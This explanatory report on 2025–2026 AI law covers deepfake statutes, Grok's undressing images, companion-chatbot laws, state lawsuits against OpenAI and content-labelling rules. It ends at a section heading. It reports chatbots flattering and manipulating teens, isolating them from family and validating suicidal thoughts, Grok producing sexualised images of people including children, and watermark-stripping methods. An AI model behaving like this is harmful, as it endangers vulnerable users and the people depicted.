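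In June federal agents seized the domain names of CFAKE and SOCFAKE, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey) describes this as the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. A publisher could argue that pictures on a site with "fake" in its name don't meet the definition of a forgery because nobody mistakes them for real ones, but the judge who issued the warrant found probable cause that the sites had broken the law. Probable cause is a much lower standard than a jury would apply, so the argument could still succeed at trial.

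Prosecutors have mostly prosecuted people with several victims. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a July review by the newsletter Court Watch, which found three successful prosecutions, each of a man who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would do as much about an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a single picture. The Aledo case was more like these, and federal prosecutors rarely charge juveniles. The duty to remove images probably matters more to a girl in Berry's position than the criminal penalties do.

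The FTC began enforcing that duty with letters. In early May 2026, its chairman reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, of the deadline (FTC, 2026). On 20 May, the agency sent warnings to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In the FTC's template for the warning letter (2026), staff allege that the recipient is a covered platform with no removal process and ask it to respond within 48 hours.

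It is strange to demand a removal process from nudify companies, because users normally post the pictures somewhere else. A company could add a request form, comply with the letter and go on making fake nudes. The FTC can use only the powers Congress gave it, and Congress did not ban the tools. As of late September, the agency does not seem to have sued any platform over a missed deadline or published complaint figures, so it is hard to say how well the 48-hour rule works.

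### Grok, and Minnesota's attempt to ban the tool

Around the New Year of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. Both the requests and the resulting images were public. Many of the images showed women, and some children, in bikinis. Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, recalls that Musk helped promote the trend by having Grok put Musk's head on a picture of a man in a bikini. When reporters pointed out that people were doing this to children, Musk said anyone who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences". Several people sued xAI, and xAI later sued some of Grok's users.

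The TAKE IT DOWN Act was of limited use here. Its removal duty would not take effect for more than four months, and most bikini pictures would not have counted as intimate. Prosecutors could in principle have charged xAI over fully nude images. Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, does not apply to federal crimes. But prosecutors would have had to prove that xAI "knowingly" published a particular image, which is difficult if a machine made and posted it within seconds.

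Almost every state has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, though Cole points out that Ohio, where Strahler lived, has no law specifically on them. Minnesota went further in 2026 with HF 1606, which targets the companies that provide the tools. It prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photograph did not. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation, more than nine times the federal maximum for a missed removal.

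xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that Minnesota was restricting speech because of its content, and that the ban covered too much lawful speech. A district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota says it acted because of the "staggering" amount of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok generate. xAI replies that its image tool has rigorous protections against such use.

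Some of xAI's critics also think the law is badly drafted. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, writes that nudify apps deserve to be shunned but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad". No court has made a final ruling on whether the ban is overbroad.

Meta and Google endorsed a federal Act that did not regulate image generators, while xAI went to court over a Minnesota law that regulated them. One lawsuit is weak evidence about a whole industry, and xAI had more to lose than most companies after January. Still, frontier-risk measures also put duties on developers, so their reception will probably be closer to that of the Minnesota law than that of the federal Act. These measures may be easier to defend in court, because requiring an audit restricts speech much less directly than banning the creation of certain pictures.

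### The UK and the EU

The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime in Britain to share intimate deepfakes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create one without the consent of the person shown, or to ask someone else to. The government brought this offence into force only in February 2026, after the Grok images had appeared. It also said it would ban nudification tools through its Crime and Policing Bill.

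The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January under the Online Safety Act. That law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, so for a large platform Ofcom's potential penalties are far more serious than the FTC's, at least in theory.

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of non-consensual sexual deepfakes. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The AI Act, as first passed, did not ban nudify tools and mainly required that deepfakes be labelled.

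The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act appear to change this by banning nudifier applications. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology vendor, described the ban in May and gave December 2026 as the reported start of enforcement. If that date has held, the EU's ban is just beginning to apply, about two months after an American court suspended Minnesota's. American companies that sell image tools in Europe would then have to block nudification there, whatever happens in Minnesota.

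### Two bills still before Congress

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, with damages of at least $150,000. This would settle the doubt about the 2022 statute and give victims a remedy that doesn't depend on a prosecutor or the FTC. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In January 2026, during the uproar over Grok, the Senate passed it again and sent it to the House.

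The broader NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance, and require platforms to remove unauthorised copies when notified. Its supporters include actors' and musicians' organisations, whose members worry about lost work as well as abuse. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it went to the judiciary committees of both chambers. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so any that have not passed both chambers by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

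### Election deepfakes and *Kohls v. Bonta*

Laws against political deepfakes spread almost as quickly as intimate-image laws, and more than two dozen states had passed one by the end of 2025. They have done much worse in court, and the clearest example is the California case *Kohls v. Bonta*.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, in which an AI copy of her voice was used to call her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it. California Governor Gavin Newsom said that such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills that could apply to it. AB 2839 prohibited maliciously distributing deceptive AI-altered material about a candidate in the 120 days before an election, if it was likely to damage the candidate's reputation or chances. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material after someone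 reported it. Kohls sued, and X later joined the challenge to AB 2655.

The federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. The First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, including much false speech. A state that restricts political speech must show that no less restrictive measure would work. Mendez thought people could answer a misleading video with speech of their own, and compared the law to "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen.

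Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230, which bars states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. He ruled that requiring platforms to remove users' election videos treated the platforms as publishers, and he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

Intimate-image laws have fared better in court because they cover a different kind of speech. A fake nude of a private person contributes nothing to public debate, and the victim can't undo the harm by replying. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images, most of them under the same strict test that Mendez applied. Congress copied several features that helped those state laws survive, including the exception for matters of public concern. A political parody like Kohls's would probably fall within that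 exception even if it contained nudity.

In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that people may possess AI-generated child abuse images at home if the images depict no real child, as Cole reports. The ruling doesn't threaten the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers only the publication of images of identifiable people.

### Is the federal removal duty constitutional?

Civil liberties groups that oppose the Act mostly accept that publishing these images should be a crime. They object to the removal duty, which is broader and lacks the criminal part's exception for matters of public concern. Someone can therefore demand the removal of a newsworthy picture that was legal to publish, such as a photograph showing that prison guards had stripped a detainee. The Act gives the user who posted it no right to contest the removal. American copyright law has a similar takedown system, but it lets users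 object and sue people who file knowingly false claims.

The penalties also give platforms a reason to remove almost anything. Even a 1 percent chance of the maximum penalty for leaving a picture up has an expected cost of about $530, far more than a typical post earns. Removing a lawful picture costs a platform almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that remove pictures in good faith. Someone could exploit this to harass an adult performer by claiming to represent the performer and asking platforms to remove consensual videos.

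Supporters can answer that a platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake, but can't make classmates forget a fake nude they have already seen. They can also argue that intimate images are easier to recognise than misleading political claims, so reviewers should make fewer mistakes, and that the "reasonably comply" standard lets a platform refuse requests it has good grounds to doubt. These are good reasons for a short deadline but weaker ones for denying users any appeal, since Congress could have let users contest a removal afterwards without leaving any picture up longer.

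Some critics worry more about who enforces the duty. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the bill himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, and the Act doesn't let him remove criticism that contains no intimate image. But the FTC can choose which platforms to pursue, and a company that fears the administration might remove doubtful pictures of politicians more readily than those of other people.

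If the FTC sues a platform, the platform may well rely on Section 230, as the opponents of California's AB 2655 did. That defense would be less certain here, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws but not other federal statutes. The Congressional Research Service expects a court would first try to read the two laws as consistent. If it could not, the FTC might argue that Congress implicitly repealed part of Section 230 when it passed the Act.

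## What do companion-chatbot and child-safety laws require?

New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025. It requires little more than reminding users that they are talking to a machine and referring anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service. By October 2026, California had added requirements for risk assessments, outside audits and time limits for children, and New York had banned chatbots from flattering minors or posing as their friends. Most of the stricter rules start in 2027, so there is hardly any evidence yet on whether they work.

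### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected it, but a judge rejected that defence in May 2025 and let the case proceed on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. The two sides later settled, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for legislators.

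Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for homework, and the conversations gradually became more personal. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him advice on methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

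In August 2025, the month the Raines sued, State Senator Steve Padilla told Adam's story in a letter urging colleagues to support a chatbot bill (Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025)). Maria Raine testified for a stricter bill the next April, and the legislature named it Adam's Law. Alex Bores, who sponsored a chatbot bill in the New York Assembly, also cited Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

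Setzer was using a product built for role-play, but Raine was using a general assistant. A law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered Raine's case.

### The first laws: notices and crisis referrals

New York passed its first chatbot rules as part of the state budget, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*. The law covers chatbots that simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Since 5 November 2025, their operators have had to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users who show them to a crisis service. At the start of each session and every three hours after that, operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human. Fines help pay for suicide prevention, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul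 Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

California's SB 243, which became law on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025)), defines a companion chatbot differently, as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters and some voice-activated devices.

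In California, a companion-chatbot operator must publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. These extra duties depend on actual knowledge, so a company that never learns its users' ages could largely avoid them.

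SB 243 lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's first law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

### Oregon and Washington regulate the relationship

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, both passed in March 2026, take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 243, they require notices and crisis referrals, but they also restrict how a chatbot may try to hold a child's attention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares the three laws.

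Washington's longer list covers excessive praise, imitating a romantic relationship, discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to withdraw from family, and asking for gifts or spending to keep the relationship going. A chatbot may not claim to be human, and minors must get a reminder every hour instead of every three hours. Washington's crisis protocol must also cover eating disorders.

Oregon's law mainly targets rewards that keep children using a chatbot. It also prohibits output that would "simulate emotional dependence", a phrase it does not define. If a user is still in distress after a referral, the operator must provide "additional intervention", which is also undefined and could mean anything from repeating the hotline number to calling for help.

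The two states also differ on when a company has to treat a user as a minor. Oregon requires only "reason to believe" the user is one, while Washington requires actual knowledge unless the service is directed to children. An Oregon operator therefore risks breaking the law if it ignores a user's repeated mentions of eighth-grade homework.

Users can sue under both the Oregon and Washington laws. Oregon sets damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, as in SB 243. Washington uses its general consumer protection act, which sets no fixed sum for these violations, so a family there would have to prove a loss.

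### California's Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but changes companies' duties toward children. Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027 (statute text published by CalMatters, 2026).

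If a 15-year-old opens a chatbot app that autumn, the company must either use the age signal that another California law requires phones and app stores to send or give every user the protections meant for children. It can't avoid this requirement by saying it doesn't know her age.

Before releasing a chatbot, a company must assess whether it could harm children physically, financially or psychologically, violate their privacy or discriminate against them. The company must also take reasonable steps against the risks it finds. For a child under 16, the default settings prevent the chatbot from remembering earlier conversations or sending push notifications, and limit chats to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Because the child is under 16, a parent can also block the chatbot altogether.

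The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in the child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering the child more than the context warrants. The chatbot may still give age-appropriate information about matters such as abuse and bullying.

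If she mentions suicide, the app must refer her to a crisis service. If the company decides there is a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a linked parent or connect her directly to a crisis line. If it learns that she has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records would be important evidence in a lawsuit like the Raines'.

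An independent auditor must check whether the company complies, first by January 2029 and then every two years. A new version that increases the risk to children needs an audit before release. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

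Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently left push notifications on for 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. Children can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's rules for users known to be minors and does not seem to delay the repeal. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so from January to July 2027 the state might not require chatbots to remind children to take breaks.

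### How the bill changed, and why OpenAI backed it

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have prohibited companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm (California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025)). Governor Newsom vetoed it because it might have led to a total ban on minors using these chatbots. His worry was reasonable, because a company can make harmful answers rare but would struggle to show that a general-purpose model is incapable of giving one.

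AB 1064's sponsor, the child-safety group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure for 2026. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's content and to a company helping write its own rules. The partners halted the campaign, and legislators built SB 1119 on parts of the measure's framework.

The bill then changed a good deal over the summer. The table compares the final text with the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July.

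| Subject | Draft analysed in July 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year, from 180 days after the attorney general issues rules | Every two years, from January 2029 at the latest |
| Attorney general's access | Every audit report | A summary, with the full report available for cause |
| Lawsuits by children | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages |
| Warnings to parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | For an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, with a crisis-line connection as an alternative |
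| Push notifications | Off by default during certain hours | Off by default at all times |
| Romantic behaviour | No separate rule | Reasonable measures to prevent it |

A later draft also included a general duty to ensure that chatbots pose no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, which would have let prosecutors act on dangers that nobody had thought to list. Legislators removed the duty before the final vote.

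Enforcement therefore became weaker, while several rules on chatbot behaviour became stricter. Some supporters had asked for language closer to New York's bill, and the committee's staff had suggested it. Industry groups had complained that compliance would be burdensome, particularly for startups, and the audit exemption for smaller companies partly addresses that complaint.

OpenAI supported SB 1119. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, told Newsom that the bill "establishes a strong framework", although she hoped to "improve key provisions" later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak with Newsom about the legislation the week before it passed, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. It is unclear which changes, if any, the company's lobbying led to.

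OpenAI had commercial reasons to accept the law. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger restrictions, and the law would make competitors bear similar costs. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company backed three other California AI bills at about the same time, while calling for national rules. The endorsement suggests that a large developer can accept independent audits, at least when they concern child safety and the first is more than two years away.

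### New York's ban on 12 features

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, has no risk assessments or audits. It prohibits a list of features outright unless the company has determined that the user is an adult. According to the text of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), a chatbot may not, among other things:

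- suggest that it is human, alive or experiencing emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user
- present output as its own opinions, even when the user asks for them
- flatter the user
- ask unsolicited questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response
- use information about the user's health or personal life from a previous session, or from more than 12 hours ago
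- encourage secrecy, self-isolation, self-harm or disordered eating

The definition is much broader than the one in New York's first law. It covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer service bots, research tools and technical assistants are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. Internal business tools are also exempt.

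The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't specify whether a violation is one message, one conversation or one child. If a court counted each message as a violation, 100 flattering replies to one teenager could cost $2.5 million. Families can't sue under this law, but they can still bring other claims, as the Raines did.

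The table sets out who can enforce each of the six laws, and when.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty or damages | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Attorney general | $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Injured users and attorney general | No fixed damages | January 2027 |
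| California SB 1119 | Public prosecutors and harmed children | $5,000 or $15,000 per child per violation; actual damages | Mostly July 2027 |
| New York, 2026 | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation | January 2027 |

### Do these laws cover ChatGPT?

New York's 2026 law almost certainly covers ChatGPT, because it applies to nearly any chatbot that can discuss more than one subject. The other laws are less clear about whether they cover ChatGPT.

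California and Washington define companion chatbots by what they can do, whatever they were designed for. ChatGPT can hold a friendly conversation over many sessions. Staff of the California committee concluded that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots, and noted that Altman had promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 as a framework for products like ChatGPT for Teens, so it would find it hard to argue that SB 1119 doesn't apply.

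Oregon's law and New York's first law define which chatbots they cover by what the chatbot does. An assistant that remembers earlier chats, brings up a user's feelings unprompted and keeps discussing personal matters would be covered. The same assistant with its memory switched off might not be. This test excludes ordinary homework tools, but a company may not know in advance whether a conversation will meet it. Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT, for example, did not meet the test at first but apparently did by the end.

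Companies that operate nationally will probably not build a different chatbot for each state. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the ambiguity to push some of them towards the most restrictive standard. If so, New York's definition could affect chatbots in other states.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida was the first state to sue, in June.

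The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it. The attorneys general want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They rely on general consumer protection laws, which already prohibit misleading customers about a product's safety. The states also blame OpenAI for AI agents that hacked other companies, so the suits cover both child safety and a frontier risk.

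OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young people. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. The states respond that the current version may be no safer.

The eight suits came too late to have caused most of the laws described here. California had already enacted SB 1119, and New York's legislature had passed its ban in June. The suits do show that concern about chatbots extends beyond Democratic states, and that officials can act without a new statute.

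### Why Congress has not finished a bill

Congress has passed no law on companion chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsors the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, has a separate bill, the CHAT Act. The House put its chatbot rules, the SAFE Bots Act, into a larger child-safety package, the KIDS Act, and acted on the package in June 2026. The Senate has not finished work on it.

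One obstacle is that the House and Senate bills take different approaches. The House's SAFE Bots Act relies mainly on disclosures, crisis referrals and reminders to take breaks, much like the first state laws. The Senate's GUARD Act would ban children from using companion chatbots. Families who want a ban may find the House bill too weak, while companies with teenage users have more to lose from the Senate bill.

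Preemption is probably another obstacle to a federal law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so a child-safety bill needs support from both parties. Senators from California or New York have little reason to vote for federal rules that would replace their states' stricter ones. The states' progress may therefore have made a federal law harder to pass, while drawing more attention to the subject.

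### Vague terms, age checks and lost help

The most common objection is that some of these laws are unclear about what they prohibit. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." If a pupil asks a chatbot which of two essay drafts it prefers, "I like the second one" could count as a personal opinion under New York's law, while "the second one is clearer" probably would not.

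Supporters can reply that many laws use terms such as "reasonable" and leave the details to regulators and courts. New York's attorney general can issue rules that clarify the list, but can also add features to it. Companies had about nine weeks between the signing and the start date, which is very little time to redesign a product around still-unclear terms. California's standard is more lenient, because a company that took reasonable measures has not broken the law just because its chatbot flatters someone.

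Age checks also affect adults, because a company can't treat children differently without checking everyone's age. In New York, a company can't accept a user's word that they are an adult, and an adult who refuses a check will get the restricted version, which doesn't remember personal matters. To limit the loss of privacy, the law requires companies to delete the information after the check and to offer a method that needs no government ID or preserves anonymity. California's age signal requires less from users, but it works only if a parent sets up the device correctly. A child who borrows an adult's phone may appear to be an adult.

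The laws may also take away something useful. Research cited by the California committee found that people value companion chatbots for comfort and conversation without judgment. A teenager who can't talk to a parent about being bullied may be better off with a chatbot than with nobody. New York's memory rule would keep the chatbot from drawing on what that teenager had said about the bullying the day before. Supporters can answer that a chatbot's persistence and sympathy make it dangerous when it starts agreeing with a child's worst ideas.

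Companies could also respond by excluding minors. Under SB 1119, an operator that doesn't allow children still has to determine users' ages and explain how it does so, but it doesn't have to provide parental controls or undergo risk assessments and audits. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it might have kept children off chatbots, but excluding them may still be the cheapest way for smaller companies to comply. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 after Setzer's death and several lawsuits, though no law required it to.

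These laws may also face constitutional challenges. Committee staff in California think states can regulate text a machine generates on its own, because no human chose the words. The Setzer ruling gives that view some support, but it came early in a case that later settled. Some legal scholars think that power depends on how closely people shaped the model's output. A ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" looks harder to defend than a duty to refer a suicidal child to a hotline.

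### Do the safeguards work?

The earliest requirements were notices meant to correct users' belief that they are talking to a person, and these may be the least effective. Researchers cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that users often know a chatbot isn't a person and still find the relationship meaningful, so a reminder every three hours would give those users no new information.

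A crisis referral alone may not be enough. OpenAI has told the court in the Raine case that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, the referrals did not save him, and they came in the same conversations that his parents say encouraged him.

The evidence is better for the problem that the newer design rules address. A March 2026 study in *Science*, also cited by the committee, found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's answers did. Even one flattering conversation made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted the flattering AI more, so a company that removes the flattery may lose users to one that doesn't. A rule that binds every company could remove that disadvantage, but the study did not test whether legal limits reduce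 flattery or prevent harm.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media said some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they worked. The group is not a neutral tester because it campaigns for stricter laws, though it had partnered with OpenAI on a ballot measure earlier that year.

California's time limits will probably affect only the heaviest users. OpenAI says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, far below the two-hour limit. A small group could still talk to it for hours, and they may well be the ones most at risk. AsiaOne reports that Common Sense Media's research director for young people questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

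Better data will take until at least July 2027, when SB 243 requires companies to begin submitting annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The office will publish data from these reports, which will help show how companies handle users in crisis, but not how many users would have come to harm without the law.

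## What do content-labelling rules require?

Content-labelling rules require companies to mark the pictures, video and sound that their AI systems produce. These marks have to stay with a file while people copy, edit and share it, unlike the notices required by chatbot laws, which appear during a conversation. The main rules in the EU and California took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, platforms often lost or ignored the marks. In an October 2025 audit, five large social platforms labelled only a third of the AI-made posts that testers uploaded.

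### Notices, signed records and hidden patterns

A visible notice is a caption, logo or icon that anyone can read without special software. Cropping the picture often removes it. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's labelling law, argues that visible labels imply that everything unlabelled is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

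Signed metadata is a record stored inside the file. When an AI generator saves a picture, it records which system made the picture and when, adds a hash of the image, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has since changed the image or the date. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main weakness of signed metadata is that people can delete the whole record, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. The file then looks like any other picture without metadata.

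A hidden watermark is a pattern that the generator adds to a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. The company's detector looks for this pattern. A watermark can survive when the metadata is deleted, and C2PA's system can use it to find a stored copy of that metadata. But the California committee's staff warn that screenshots, file compression and programs such as Photoshop can strip watermarks fairly easily. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes a tool that deliberately removes watermarks and needs no access to the detector. After the tool was used, even the most resistant of the newer watermarks tested was detectable in only 43 percent of images.

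People can also fake a watermark. If someone gives a real photograph to an AI generator and asks for it back unaltered, the copy may carry the generator's mark. A politician caught on camera could then point to the mark as proof that the photograph is fake.

According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the EU's code of practice generally calls for AI companies to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough.

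### One picture, from generator to social platform

Suppose that in January 2027 a travel company in Los Angeles uses an AI generator to make a realistic picture of a hotel's beach that looks much better than the actual beach. The company posts the picture on a large social platform, where people in California and Germany see it.

The first duty falls on the generator's developer. California requires the developer to embed a hidden record in the picture with the developer's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the picture. The developer must also offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from its system, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). EU law also requires a machine-readable mark.

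An employee then crops the picture and brightens the sky in an ordinary photo editor. California treats both as minor modifications, which need no new mark. If the software drops the metadata when it saves the file, the record is lost. California's rule against stripping such records covers large platforms but not editing software. If the employee had used an AI editor to add palm trees, the tool's developer would have had to embed its own record.

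Once the travel company posts the picture, it probably has to tell viewers in the EU that the picture is artificial. The AI Act places this duty on "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system professionally. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the European Commission's guidelines treat an AI image as a deepfake if it makes a product look better than it is, and that posting one on the open internet may be enough to bring a foreign company under the rule. A tourist who posted the same picture for fun would not have this duty, because the Act exempts personal use. Neither would a platform that only hosted the picture.

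California, by contrast, places no duty on the travel company but does regulate large platforms. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data, meaning information about a file's origin. Platforms must tell users when such data is available, let them inspect it, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. If the photo editor has already deleted the metadata, the platform has none to show. The watermark may have survived, but platforms only have to look for data in widely adopted standard formats, which may not include a company's private watermark.

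A platform can also miss a record that is still in the file. Meta's AI tool labels some of its pictures in a metadata field that Instagram reads. IPTC, the press industry's standards body, reports in *AI disclosure on social media* that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise those pictures as AI-generated, evidently because they did not check that field.

It is unclear who is liable in the EU if someone deliberately strips the marks from a deepfake and it spreads. Slaughter and May suggests that regulators could blame the developer for a weak mark or the platform for carrying the picture.

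### What the EU requires, and since when

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to mark content and deployers to label it. This second duty covers deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

The EU's 2026 amendments delayed the marking duty until 2 December for systems already on the market before 2 August, but the duty applied to newer systems immediately, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Most well-known generators predate August, so there has been hardly any time to see how well their developers comply.

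According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary and adds no legal duties. Companies that sign it get a recognised way to show that they comply, and authorities may reduce their fines, though signing doesn't prove compliance. By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Neither TikTok nor xAI was on the list.

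Under the Commission's final guidelines, a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can count as a deepfake, because such a person could plausibly exist, but an advertisement that shows a real product against an AI-made background does not count as one. The guidelines also say that nobody has to label pictures made before August 2026, and that developers don't have to mark AI translations, source code or output that one machine sends to another.

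### California's three versions

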